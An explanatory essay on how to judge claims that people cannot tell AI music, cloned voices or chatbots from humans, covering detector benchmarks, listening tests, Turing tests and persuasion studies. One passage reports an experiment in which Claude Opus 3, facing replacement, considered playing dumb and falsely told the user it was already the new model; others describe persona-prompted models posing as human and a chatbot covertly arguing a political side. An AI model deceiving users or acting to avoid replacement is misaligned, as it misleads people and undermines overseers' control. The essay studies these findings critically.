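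Newer Suno songs contain detectable traces too. In *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026) used 5,000 Suno v5 tracks and 5,000 human tracks. After training on Suno v5, the peak method was nearly perfect on unaltered audio. SpecTTTra, which they did not retrain, rated a random Suno v5 track as more machine-like than a random human track only 71% of the time. This is equivalent to scoring 71% on a forced-choice test, where guessing would give 50%.

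### MUSEBENCH and unfamiliar human music

Liu and colleagues tested eleven detectors on MUSEBENCH, their collection of 361,166 tracks, including music from ten generators. Most of the tests used 10-second excerpts. The table shows results for five of the detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of machine tracks identified correctly and the percentage of human tracks identified correctly, so guessing gives 50%.

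| Detector | Balanced accuracy, generators used in training | Lowest balanced accuracy, generator left out of training | Unfamiliar human tracks called human |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 100.0% | 99.6% | 28.4% |
| AST | 100.0% | 96.3% | 79.8% |
| ConvNeXt | 99.8% | 79.5% | 43.5% |
| M5 | 94.3% | 50.8% | 75.8% |
| Deezer's peak method | 97.6% | 51.0% | 94.4% |

For the middle column, Liu and colleagues left out one generator at a time and tested the detector on its music. The last column covers 8,672 tracks uploaded to the Free Music Archive before 2010. These tracks are a good negative control because they predate modern generators.

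ResNet18 was almost perfect on every left-out generator, yet it labelled nearly 72% of the old human tracks machine-made. It may have learned what the human recordings in its training data sounded like and labelled everything else machine-made. The test with left-out generators could not reveal this, because its human music always came from the same two sources. The peak method recognised most of the old human music but missed 97% of the tracks from Lyria RealTime, a Google generator, when that generator was left out of training. When such a detector labels a track human, it may only mean that the detector found none of the traces it learned in training.

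Of the two commercial detectors tested, Ircam Amplify had a balanced accuracy of 81.0% and Resemble AI had 46.9%. Resemble AI wrongly flagged 71% of human tracks as machine-made.

Detectors can also succeed by recognising how the files were stored. *IncrementDET* checked for this by treating each of six collections of human music as if it came from a generator, and training a classifier to separate it from other human music. Five of these classifiers had error rates of 25% to 41%, compared with an average of 0.6% for real generators. Ordinary differences between collections therefore explain little of the success with generators. But the sixth classifier had an error rate of only 0.15%, because the files in its collection were low-bitrate MP3s.

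Clip length also made detection look more successful than it was. Five of the generators produced only ten-second clips, while the other music was longer. When the researchers cut human tracks to ten seconds and filled the rest with silence, SpecTTTra labelled all of them machine-made, up from 0.5%. The main experiments avoided this problem by using the same five-second window for every track.

Even with these precautions, music from new generators was hard to detect. The *IncrementDET* detector, at a threshold meant to wrongly flag 5% of human tracks, caught 26% of recent Suno tracks when its training data included no Suno music. Adding 25 Suno tracks to the training data raised this to 57%.

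### Television and edited songs

Detectors that work well on clean recordings can do much worse on broadcast audio. In *Assessing AI-Generated Music Detection in Real-World Broadcast Monitoring*, López-Ayala, Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues (2026) first tested two detectors on clean recordings of 476 human tracks and Suno's continuations of them, which closely matched the originals in style and key. Given a random machine track and a random human track, the detector trained on clean music gave the machine track the more machine-like score 99.8% of the time. This fell to 71% on 40 hours of television clips they had collected, in which speech or sound effects often covered the music. The second detector, trained on music mixed with speech, reached 78% on the same clips.

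The fall looks much worse in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of machine clips caught with the share of flags that are correct. For the detector trained on clean music, F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.19. With equal amounts of human and machine music, an F1 of 0.19 means the detector caught only about one machine clip in ten, provided at least half its flags were correct. Its scores still partly separated human from machine music, but its threshold was far too high for television. Lowering the threshold would catch more machine music but also wrongly flag more human music.

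López-Ayala and colleagues included a track as machine music only if five detectors, among them the one trained on clean music, all flagged its clean version. The television clips therefore show how much broadcasting weakens traces that were already clear. The test left out machine music that any of the five missed in a clean recording, so detectors could do worse across all machine music on television.

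Human editing can leave traces that resemble a generator's. In *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task*, Moroşanu, Cecan and colleagues (2026) collected YouTube versions of 95 songs and trained a network to tell AI versions from edited ones, such as remixes. They kept all versions of a song in the same part of the data, so the network could not succeed by recognizing songs from training. The network's balanced accuracy was 81.1%.

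The published scores fit 50 correct answers on 56 AI videos and 35 on 48 edited ones, so the network wrongly flagged 27% of the edited videos. Moroşanu and colleagues attribute the result to their test set, which had 45 and 52 videos, but the totals of 56 and 48 match the validation set they used to choose their decision rule. They may have swapped two rows in a table. If they didn't, the 81.1% is probably a little too high. Some labels may also be wrong, because you can't always tell from a YouTube upload whether its editor used AI.

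### What a detectable difference implies

A judge's success sets a minimum for how much two collections of recordings differ. If they were identical, any judge would say "machine" equally often for both, apart from chance. More generally, for any human or software judge,

hit rate − false-alarm rate ≤ *D*

where *D* is the total variation distance between the collections, which runs from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. In the Brazilian test, listeners called 58% of Suno songs and 46% of human songs AI, so *D* was at least about 0.12. The peak method flagged 97.2% of the machine tracks and 2.0% of the human tracks in MUSEBENCH, so *D* was at least about 0.95 there. The songs were different, but both results could hold for the same songs, because a judge who does badly sets no upper limit on *D*. The same goes for software that does badly.

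However, *D* counts every difference, including those that have nothing to do with composition. Afchar and colleagues' classifier learned to flag human compositions simply because a decoder had rebuilt the audio. A machine's composition can equally well reach listeners without passing through a decoder, as EMI's did in Oregon:

| Recording | Composer | Decoder traces expected |
|---|---|---|
| A pianist plays Bach into a microphone | Human | No |
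| Encodec compresses and rebuilds that recording | Human | Yes |
| A generator with such a decoder produces a song | Machine | Yes |
| A pianist plays EMI's invention into a microphone | Machine | No |

A detector that relies on these traces would be wrong about the composer in the second and fourth cases, so it can't refute a claim that a machine composes well. It can still show that a generator's recordings differ from human ones, even if no listener hears the difference. Traces of the decoder are useful evidence for a streaming service that wants to label generated files, but they don't matter to a café owner choosing background music, who needs to know only what customers hear.

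Researchers could test for differences in composition by passing human recordings through the generator's decoder and training a new classifier to separate them from the generator's songs. If the classifier still succeeded, something besides the decoder would have to differ, though this could be the singing or the mix rather than the composition. Outsiders can run this experiment with open generators but not with Suno, whose decoder is not public. Using scores instead of recordings avoids the problem. The function in *Bach or Mock?* that outperformed human experts graded only the notes, so the difference it detected must have been in the composition.

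Some detectors for recorded songs also use musical features, as the full title of *Beyond Artifacts* (2026) indicates. Liu and colleagues looked for musical oddities in generated audio and found piano passages with more than ten notes played at once. They also extracted the chords from 30 rock tracks by Suno and Udio and judged that most differed substantially from the genre's usual progressions. The sample is small and chord-recognition software makes mistakes, so the result means little without the same analysis of human rock songs.

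Even a reliable musical difference would not show that the machine composes badly. Software that could tell Haydn's quartets from Mozart's would be detecting a difference in composition, but that would not show that either composer was unable to write a quartet. A difference shows that a generator lacks an ability only if it is a failure at something the ability requires, such as keeping to a key when the user has asked for one.

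## Cloned voices, chatbots and the step from being mistaken for human to deceiving

Sturm and Ben-Tal deceived the critics who reviewed their album by the invented Ó Conaill family. The program that composed the tunes had no part in the story about the family. A headline saying that AI fools people blurs this difference, because it can mean any of three things:

1. People mistake a machine's output for a human's.
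2. People can use the system to deceive others.
3. The system itself causes false beliefs because they serve its goal.

A fooled rate shows how often people mistook a machine for a human. It provides some evidence about misuse, though less than it seems to, and almost none about whether the system itself deceives.

Deception by a system is hard to define, since software can also cause false beliefs by accident. *AI deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) defines it as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This definition does not require the system to have beliefs or desires like a person's. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high misleads people systematically, but it isn't deceptive, because it isn't pursuing any outcome. A sales chatbot would be deceptive if its training rewarded it for sales and it learned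 to falsely claim that products were running out.

### A listening test of cloned voices

Voice cloning creates a synthetic voice from a fairly small amount of a person's speech. King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, considers synthetic speech natural enough to mislead listeners. People have already used it to mislead voters. In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters got a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. A magician had made the recording for $150 with ElevenLabs, a commercial service that costs as little as $5 a month.

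Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested clones from the same service. They cloned the voices of 220 American speakers, using two recordings of each. 300 people each heard 40 clips, one at a time, and said whether each voice was real or AI-generated. Half the clips were real, but the listeners did not know the proportion. Clips across the collection averaged about five seconds.

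Listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real recordings. The fooled rate is therefore about 39%, and the same listeners called about 33% of the real voices AI-generated. These rates give a d′ of roughly 0.73, or about 70% correct in forced choice, with a slight bias towards answering "real". The listeners could hear the difference about as well as the Jukebox listeners could, but that is little help to someone judging a single phone call.

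In a different task, another 304 people heard two clips with different words and said whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some of the voices might be artificial.

| The two clips | "Same person" answers, median listener |
|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 83% |
| Real recordings of two people with similar voices | 11% |

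Barrington and colleagues summarise the middle row as "approximately 80%", the figure other writers usually repeat. It measures how closely a clone resembles its target. It doesn't show that listeners thought the clone was a real recording, because nobody asked them that. A person can notice that a voice sounds synthetic and still recognise whose voice it is.

Other research on synthetic voices is mixed. Queen Mary University of London's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices* describes a study in which people rated clones as realistic as human recordings. People who give equal ratings might still be able to tell the two apart. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) reports that people classified voices as real or AI-generated significantly better than chance. Barrington and colleagues' clones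 date from 2024 at the latest, so today's may well be mistaken for human more often.

### How a safety report uses the figures

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, cites the voice study in a section on AI-generated content and crime. It reports that people took clones "to be the real speaker in 80% of cases" and infers "heightened risks of impersonation". The matching task has some bearing on this claim about misuse, since an impersonator needs a voice that sounds like the right person. Listeners in that task also had no warning about AI, which makes them more like fraud victims than the listeners who judged whether voices were real were.

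The wording still goes beyond what the task tested. Listeners compared two recordings of a stranger, while someone who gets a call from a supposed daughter compares the voice with years of memories. The passage also leaves out the 39%, which is the better estimate for people who already suspect a fake, since a clone can't deceive someone who has recognised it as a clone, however well it matches its target.

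The law firm Hogan Lovells changed the claim again in a summary for businesses, writing that listeners mistake AI-generated voices "for real speakers" 80% of the time. Changing "the real speaker" to "real speakers" turns a result about whose voice people heard into one about whether a machine produced it. The study's own figure for how often listeners mistook an AI-generated voice for a human one is about half as large.

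The same passage in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that people misidentified text from OpenAI's GPT-4o as human-written 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation. It cites *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025). That paper's abstract lists three systems, ELIZA, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and gives 54% for GPT-4, so readers cannot check the 77% figure from the abstract alone.

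### Turing tests with real questions

That 54% comes from an experiment that two cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, had first reported a year earlier. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) had participants chat for five minutes with either a person or a program and then say which it was. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22% and real people 67%.

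The judges had a weak ability to tell GPT-4 from real people. They called GPT-4 a machine 46% of the time and real people 33% of the time, which gives a d′ of about 0.34. The title relies instead on the 54% of the time they called GPT-4 human being close to 50%, which is the wrong comparison when judges lean towards "human".

Jones and Bergen then ran a harder version, closer to the game Turing described in 1950. An interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a program on a split screen, knowing that one of them was a machine. After five minutes the interrogator had to say which was the human. This forced choice between the two makes response bias much less of a problem. Nearly 500 people took part across the experiments, some San Diego undergraduates and others paid participants from the website Prolific.

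UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports the results. Jones and Bergen instructed some of the models to adopt a persona, meaning a particular human character and way of writing. The last column gives each score as a d′, which is negative when interrogators tended to pick the machine as the human.

| Program | Chosen as the human | Interrogators' d′ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | −0.87 |
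| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | −0.21 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 0.51 |
| ELIZA | 23% | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 1.14 |

Interrogators who met GPT-4.5 with a persona did notice a difference between it and the human, but they took it as a sign of humanity, much as the faculty at Eastman did with Cope's mazurka. The common description of such a result as a failure to tell humans from machines leaves this out. Bergen attributes the models' wins to their making humanlike mistakes rather than showing how much they knew. If so, an interrogator who expects a machine to be knowledgeable and correct will pick the wrong witness with some confidence.

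LLaMa's 56% did not differ significantly from 50%, but as with Seo's Beethoven test, that alone doesn't show that LLaMa was equivalent to the people it competed with.

ELIZA served as a negative control, and its failure makes the other results more credible. Even so, nearly a quarter of interrogators picked ELIZA over a real person as the human, which gives some idea of how many answers came from guessing or odd reasoning. GPT-4o is vastly more capable than ELIZA but did no better, so the test doesn't measure general ability. Bergen now describes it as a measure of "humanlikeness".

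### Objections to the result

The undergraduates and Prolific workers who judged the conversations were not trained interrogators, and they had only five minutes to question two witnesses. Jones and Bergen ran a separate replication that allowed 15 minutes, and models again passed as human. Nobody seems to have repeated the test with experienced interrogators, who might know which questions current models handle badly.

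In a forum discussion of *Large language models pass the Turing test*, one reader argued that nobody should say AI has passed until it has done so under further conditions. This dispute is partly about what to call the result. Turing left most of the conditions open, so people can always ask for a longer test with better judges, but a pass still stands for the conditions tested. The experiment also omits Turing's original comparison with how often a man could pass as a woman. Using a real person as the rival seems a reasonable substitute if the question is whether people online can tell whom they are talking to.

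A more serious objection is that GPT-4.5's score depends on how hard the human witnesses tried to seem human and how good they were at it. People who gave brief, bored replies would have made any program look better. Replacing the program with a second human in some of the conversations would show how much interrogators' choices vary when both witnesses are human.

### What the interrogator's questions add

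An interrogator can make requests that nobody chose in advance, which a fixed recording does not allow. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, gave transcripts of Turing tests to readers, who could not ask questions of their own. The readers judged GPT-4 human more often than the real people. In the live two-party test, interrogators had judged the real people human 67% of the time and GPT-4 54%. If the transcripts were typical, losing the chance to follow up on doubts was enough to reverse the result.

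The San Diego students did slightly better than the online participants in the three-party test. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students could ask about things they shared with the human witness, such as details of campus life. A family could use the same method on a suspicious caller. Barrington and colleagues also recommend open-ended questions, because their listeners judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately. Their evidence is weaker, because the unscripted clips tended to be longer and a follow-up with 30 people could not clearly separate the two effects.

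Interrogators can make the test demanding through their questions, but questioning adds little if they spend their time on small talk. In the two-party test, interrogators' reasons for their verdicts had more to do with style and social or emotional impressions than with traditional ideas of intelligence. A listener who judges a song by the warmth of the singer's voice does something similar.

### An instruction to pose as human

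"The Turing test is a game about lying for the models," Jones said, adding that they seem to be very good at it. A model with a persona is supposed to make the interrogator believe it is a person. When it succeeds repeatedly, it fits Park and colleagues' definition of deception fairly well, because it systematically causes a false belief in order to win. But the experimenters chose that goal, so the model's success doesn't show whether it would deceive people without being assigned to, just as an actor's convincing performance as a murderer doesn't show whether he wants to kill anyone.

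The persona raised the rate at which GPT-4.5 passed as human from 36% to 73%. The model could impersonate a person convincingly, but it did much worse at working out for itself what kind of person to impersonate. Bergen drew the same conclusion. For models to pass as human whenever they have a reason to, they would have to do so without being given a character.

The score also leaves out what the model said. A program that wins by writing casually and making typing errors, without making a false statement about itself, scores the same as one that wins by inventing a childhood. To measure lying, a researcher would have to read the conversations and count the false statements, especially in replies to a direct question about whether the witness was human.

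Researchers who study deception by AI systems look for a link between a falsehood and a purpose. In an experiment by Meinke and colleagues, illustrated in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers told Claude Opus 3 to defend its goal at all costs, then showed it messages suggesting that a new model would replace it. The model's written reasoning included the option of playing dumb, and it then wrote to the user that it believed it was already the new model. The reasoning links the false answer to the goal, and a fooled rate cannot show such a link. But here too, the researchers supplied both the goal and its priority.

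To study any aims that a model brings to a conversation, researchers would need to remove such instructions. They could then give it an ordinary task in which misleading the other person would sometimes help and sometimes make no difference. A model that is simply wrong about itself should make false statements about equally often in both cases. If it made them much more often when they helped, error would no longer be a good explanation.

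### Why misuse calls for different samples and listeners

When a curator picks a program's best outputs, as Cope did with EMI's pieces, they are weaker evidence of what the program typically produces. But selection is realistic in a test of misuse, because a fraudster can make twenty versions of a voice message and send the most convincing one. A test that plays unselected clones therefore underestimates the danger from recorded messages. Barrington and colleagues used unselected clones, made by an automatic process with two recordings per speaker, and a patient fraudster could also supply more speech.

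The significance of the persona prompt changes in the same way. The prompt is a good reason not to credit GPT-4.5 with a wish to deceive, but anyone who wants to run a dishonest chatbot can write one. Jones considers it "relatively easy" to prompt such models to be indistinguishable from humans. A test for misuse should include the best instructions a determined person could find.

Testing whether a machine can deceive people also requires different listeners from testing whether it has mastered Bach's style. One expert who can always identify the machine is enough to refute a claim of mastery, but that expert's skill doesn't protect the thousands of people a fraudster might call, few of whom have ever studied synthetic speech. A sample of untrained adults is right for testing deception, provided it resembles the people fraudsters target. Even then, an average can understate the threat, because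 a fraudster who contacts enough people needs only a small minority to believe the message.

This argument has limits. A fraudster on a live call has to use whatever the software produces in the next second, so they have little chance to select the best output, and the victim can ask questions. Experimenters who select samples should also report how much work it took, because a clone that takes five minutes and $5 is available to far more criminals than one that takes a sound engineer a week.

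A skilled impressionist could perhaps have recorded the Biden message without AI. To find out what cloning adds, experimenters could play listeners both clones and impressionists' recordings, and report the cost of each. If listeners mistook both for the real speaker equally often, cloning would mainly have made impersonation cheaper and made it possible to target ordinary people whom no impressionist has studied.

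### From a convincing voice to a changed mind

Even a realistic misuse test usually stops when the listener answers "real". Suppose criminals make 10,000 calls with cloned voices. Two thousand people answer, 80% of them accept the voice, and 1% of those send money, which makes 16 victims. If only 40% accepted the voice, there would be eight. If 80% accepted it but only 0.1% of those sent money, there would be one or two. The listening test measures only how many people accept the voice, and the other factors could easily matter more.

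A real call differs from the laboratory in several ways, some of which could make people easier to fool and others harder. A participant who knows that some voices are fake listens for faults, while a victim at home may be distracted or frightened. Barrington and colleagues expect people to be easier to fool in ordinary life for this reason. But participants lose nothing if they answer wrongly, whereas a request for money gives people a reason to hang up and call back. A strange request may also arouse suspicion even when the voice is perfect.

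The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with deepfake videos that gives some idea of how suspicion affects detection. People identified 10.7% of the AI-generated videos without warning labels and 21.6% with them. Without the corresponding figures for genuine videos, it is unclear whether the warnings improved people's judgement or only made them more willing to call videos fake.

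Some researchers measure changes in belief directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a trivia experiment with 1,242 people and financial incentives, in which beliefs about the correct answer shifted by 17 percentage points after conversations with AI systems and by 9 after conversations with people. This comes closer to measuring deception than a fooled rate does, because trivia questions have correct answers and beliefs can shift towards a false one. The report also lists Jones and Bergen's three-party test among studies comparing how well AI systems and people persuade. That overstates what the test showed, because its interrogators only had to decide which witness was human.

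Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured persuasion under conditions closer to everyday use. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It could raise the subject only when it fit naturally into the conversation, and at most once per session. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

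The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, the shifts were 1 percentage point for the covert argument and 21 for the open conversation. The 95% confidence interval for the 1-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the covert chatbot may not have changed any votes.

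The covert chatbot seems to have been limited mainly by a lack of opportunities to argue for basic income. About 40% of the people assigned to it never had a conversation in which it mentioned basic income, even after Velez and colleagues added news stories and suggested topics to encourage such conversations. But this explains only part of the gap between the covert chatbot and the open conversation. If the covert chatbot had no effect on those 40%, its average effect on the other 60% was about 0.034/0.60, or 0.057 standard deviations, still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Most of that 60% had encountered the argument only a few times, and in passing.

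These participants knew they were talking to an AI, but the covert chatbot's purpose was hidden from them. A test of whether people can recognise machine-written text would therefore not have measured its influence. The experiment also did not measure deception by the system, because the researchers chose which side it argued, and an argument about basic income can change someone's opinion without giving them a false belief.

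We can't assume the tenfold difference applies to cloned voices, because a chatbot has to wait for its user to bring up a suitable subject, whereas a fraudster chooses the subject of the call. Researchers could run an equivalent experiment at a company whose staff had agreed to occasional security drills. Some staff would get a payment request in a clone of their manager's voice, and others would get the same request from a human impressionist or by email. The researchers would then count how many people in each group approved the payment without checking.

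## Conditions a test must meet before it counts as evidence

Nobody can judge a test until they know what its result is supposed to show. For example, if staff approved payments requested by a clone of their manager's voice, that would be evidence about the risk of fraud, but not about the software's aims.

### Validity belongs to the conclusion

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a conclusion drawn from a test score. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, an article on educational testing, Kane (2013) argues that researchers validate interpretations of scores, not the tests themselves, and that more ambitious claims need more support. He recommends writing out every step from people's answers to the final claim. To conclude that BachBot has mastered Bach's style because 51% of answers were right, for instance, someone must assume that the listeners would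 have noticed faults, that the chorales were typical and that BachBot hadn't copied them. If any of these assumptions is false, the argument fails, even though the 51% is accurate.

Bob Sturm, who helped invent the Ó Conaill family, has applied the idea to music research. Sturm and Flexer (2023), in *A Review of Validity and its Relationship to Music Information Research*, define validity as the truth of an inference made from evidence. This is stricter than Kane's view, because a conclusion can have good support and still be false. They use a standard division into four kinds, all of which apply to listening tests:

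- Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether two things really vary together. With 51 answers, Seo could not show that listeners scored close to chance.
- Internal validity concerns cause. In the Brazilian test, similar pairs were easier, but they also contained different songs.
- Construct validity concerns whether the experiment measures what the experimenter has in mind. Listeners who answer "machine" whenever they dislike a piece are giving information about their taste.
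- External validity concerns whether the result holds for other people, items and settings. Three rock tracks are a poor basis for a conclusion about AI music in general.

Sturm and Flexer demonstrate a failure of construct validity with recordings of ballroom dance music. They trained seven simple classifiers to name the dance. The best was right 72% of the time, while always giving the most common answer would score 16%. But the classifiers could have named the dances from tempo alone, without recognising rhythms, because dance competitions prescribe a tempo for each dance. When Sturm and Flexer sped up or slowed down the test recordings by up to 15% without changing the pitch, the classifiers did no better than guessing.

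Some music researchers call such a system a "horse", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered what the horse was really doing when he kept the questions the same and changed how people asked them. Experimenters can do the same with a listening test by keeping the pieces fixed and changing how they are performed. If a machine's pieces pass as human when a pianist plays them but fail on a player piano, the pianist's playing accounts for part of the result.

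*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two common threats to construct validity. A test may cover too little of the ability, as the DeepBach test did by using 12-second extracts, which left out long-range form. Something irrelevant may also change the score, as audio artefacts may have done in the Jukebox test.

These problems are widespread in AI research. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Most of the articles (78%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 17% of the benchmarks sampled any items at random, and only 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers of the same article agreed only moderately. The review also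 excluded benchmarks that need audio.

### How the tests compare

The last column of the table gives the strongest claim that the published evidence seems to support.

| Test | Claim made | Machine samples | Listeners or judges | Answer format | Items | Controls | Strongest supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cope's EMI in Oregon | EMI passes a musical Turing test | One invention, probably Cope's choice | One audience, size unreported | Match three pieces to three composers | 3 | Same pianist; a human imitation | EMI and its curator produced a piece that an audience took for Bach |
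| Soldier's children | People may not hear a lack of musical intent | Studio recordings, choice unexplained | 5 adults | Children or professionals | 8 trials | The children are the control | None about listeners in general |
| DeepBach | It harmonises convincingly in Bach's style | Extracts from 50 reharmonised chorales | 1,272 web volunteers | "Bach" or "Computer" | 400 extracts | Two simpler networks | Its short extracts convince people more often than the simpler networks' do |
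| BachBot | Imitating Bach's chorales is nearly a solved problem | Chorales with one to four machine voices | 2,336 web volunteers | Pick the Bach from a pair | 5 pairs each | Partly human versions | Volunteers as a group score close to chance on the whole chorales |
| Seo | The network's music is indistinguishable from Beethoven's | One excerpt chosen as a showcase | 53, including 20 with long training | Pick the human piece, or "unsure" | 1 pair | Same virtual piano | The network and a curator produced a passage that many people took for human |
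| Deezer | 97% of people can't tell the difference | Two tracks, choice unexplained | 9,000 adults in 8 countries | Label each track; options unpublished | 3 | None reported | Few people can label all three tracks |
| *Echoes of Humanity* | Listeners fail on random pairs and succeed on similar ones | Songs that Reddit users posted | 308 after screening | Five options per pair | 30 songs | Matched pairs; attention check | People have a weak ability to recognise Suno songs from early 2025 or before |
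| Voice clones | People detect clones poorly | Unselected clones of 220 speakers | 300 | "Real" or "AI" | 40 clips each | Real recordings | People who expect fakes miss about 39% of these clones |
| GPT-4.5 conversations | Language models pass the Turing test | Live replies | Nearly 500 | Pick the human of two | Five-minute chats | ELIZA | With a persona, GPT-4.5 can pass as human in short chats |

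A test usually supports a narrower claim than the original one, most often because of the music tested. Researchers have been more willing to add listeners than to add music. A large comparison of music generators by Florian Grötschla and others instead used many clips. *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* (2026) reports that it collected over 15,000 judgements of pairs drawn from 6,000 AI clips, so people heard each clip about five times on average. People heard each of Deezer's tracks 9,000 times. Grötschla's listeners chose the clip they preferred rather than judging where it came from, but a test of origin could spread its judgements across just as many clips.

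People have described four quite different results as a failure to tell machines from humans. Calculated from the published numbers, d′ is about 0.04 for BachBot's whole chorales, 0.3 for the Suno songs, 0.7 for the cloned voices and −0.9 for GPT-4.5 with a persona. The judges could barely distinguish BachBot's chorales from human ones, and they usually mistook GPT-4.5 for the human.

The DeepBach and GPT-4.5 tests also included much weaker machines, which did worse. The other tests do less to rule out that the judges would have accepted anything as human.

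### Nine conditions

Each condition removes an explanation for a pass other than the one the experimenter wants to establish.

1. The experimenters state the claim, and the result that would count against it, before anyone listens. Seo's claim grew from one about a single context to one about the nuances of Beethoven's style without any new listeners.
2. A stated rule decides which outputs people hear, such as the first output for each of 100 prompts. Without such a rule, a curator as skilled as Cope can make a program that rarely succeeds look reliable.
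3. The listeners are people whose failure would matter to the claim. BachBot's average hid its few experts, who scored higher.
4. The human items match the machine's in style, length, sound and performance. Deezer's only human track was from 1970, so its age may have been audible.
5. The test includes a source that lacks the ability, as Soldier's did, and a difference that suitable listeners should hear. Audio engineers include a sound of known quality, called an anchor, in MUSHRA tests, as Lerch and colleagues explain.
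6. The report gives the answer options, the scoring rule and the chance level, with separate results for human and machine items. Most of these details are missing for Deezer's survey.
7. Anyone claiming that there is no difference sets a margin beforehand and collects enough answers to test it. BachBot's test had enough answers for a narrow margin, while Seo's did not.
8. Someone checks for copying, because DeepBach may have learned from transposed copies of its own test chorales. For audio, Kader and Karmaker (2025), in *A Survey on Evaluation Metrics for Music Generation*, describe software that finds passages resembling the training music, after which people listen to the matches.
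9. The report divides the credit between the system and the people who supplied prompts, lyrics, choices, edits or performances. Loughran and O'Neill describe a framework by Simon Colton in which skill, appreciation and imagination can each come from the programmer, the computer or the audience. In EMI's case, much of the appreciation came from Cope.

Not every claim needs all nine, and some conditions change with the claim:

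| Condition | Musical capability | Misuse by people | Deception by the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim fixed in advance | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Sampling rule | Random sample | Best output that a stated effort can find | Random sample of the system's replies |
| Suitable listeners | People who know the style | People whom a criminal might target | Less important than what the system does |
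| Matched human items | Needed | Only as close as in real life | Not needed |
| Control | A simpler program | A method that criminals already have | The same task when misleading people gains nothing |
| Chance level | Needed | Needed if people judge the source | Needed if people judge the source |
| Equivalence margin | Needed for "no difference" | Not needed | Not needed |
| Originality check | Needed | Not needed | Needed, to rule out memorised replies |
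| Division of credit | Needed | Report the cost and skill required | Needed, to rule out an instruction to deceive |

Originality doesn't matter for misuse, because a fraudster can do as much harm with a copied recording as with an original one. Fooling listeners is never enough to show deception by the system itself. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes a guide for grading studies of AI behaviour. To get the top grade for construct validity, a study must separate the behaviour it claims to find from similar ones, such as strategic deception from sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. It must also address whether the system was only following instructions. The test of GPT-4.5 with a persona would not meet that standard, because it relied on an instruction to adopt that persona.

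### The case for blind tests

A blind test records how listeners respond, which matters because most musicians want people to hear their music, and it doesn't require a theory of creativity. It also hides the label that says whether a human or a machine wrote the piece. In Wu and Holmes's experiment, the label slightly changed how engaging people found the music. An expert may likewise mark a piece down because they know a machine wrote it.

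If a machine passes a test that meets the conditions for capability, and a simpler program fails it, sceptics have to explain the result. The most likely explanation is that the machine has learned much of what those listeners pay attention to. Even if this is imitation, it is not trivial, since music teachers set exercises in Bach's style because doing them well takes knowledge of harmony.

Loughran and O'Neill accept that students do such exercises but object that the exercises do not produce great compositions. Lerch and colleagues warn that musical Turing tests reward imitation too much and creativity too little. Both objections are sound, but they count only against claims about creativity. If a company claims that its program can write in the style of Bach, a test of imitation is appropriate.

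### Experts, musical partners and checkable tasks

Developers learn little from a pass or fail. Agres, Forth and Wiggins, in *Evaluation of musical creativity and musical metacreation systems*, call Cope's concert tests "very broad-brush" because the tests give no specific information for improving a system or a theory. An expert can give such detail by pointing to a weak bass line or an abrupt change of key. In a study that Loughran and O'Neill describe, experienced judges assessed chorales from three programs, and the researchers analysed the judgements statistically to learn what a better program would need.

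Expert ratings may not be comparable across studies because, according to Kader and Karmaker, researchers usually define their own criteria. Separate scales would help, and *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* proposes measuring value, novelty and surprise. A perfect copy of a Bach chorale should then score high for value and low for novelty, although it would count as a success in a blind test for origin.

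A test of whether a system can make music with people needs to have people play or work with it, as in Pachet and Roy's jazz gig. A system can produce excellent recordings and still be useless to a composer who wants to change one chord. Lerch and colleagues also recommend studying whether musicians can control a generator and enjoy using it.

Anyone can check whether a program has met certain requests, such as to harmonise a given tune for four voices, reach B minor in the fourth bar and avoid parallel octaves. Software can count the failures in the score, so nobody has to judge whether the music sounds human. However, a piece that meets every demand can still be dull. Lerch and colleagues consider such checks fairly straightforward when the request sets a measurable target, but warn that a measure becomes less informative once developers train systems to satisfy it.

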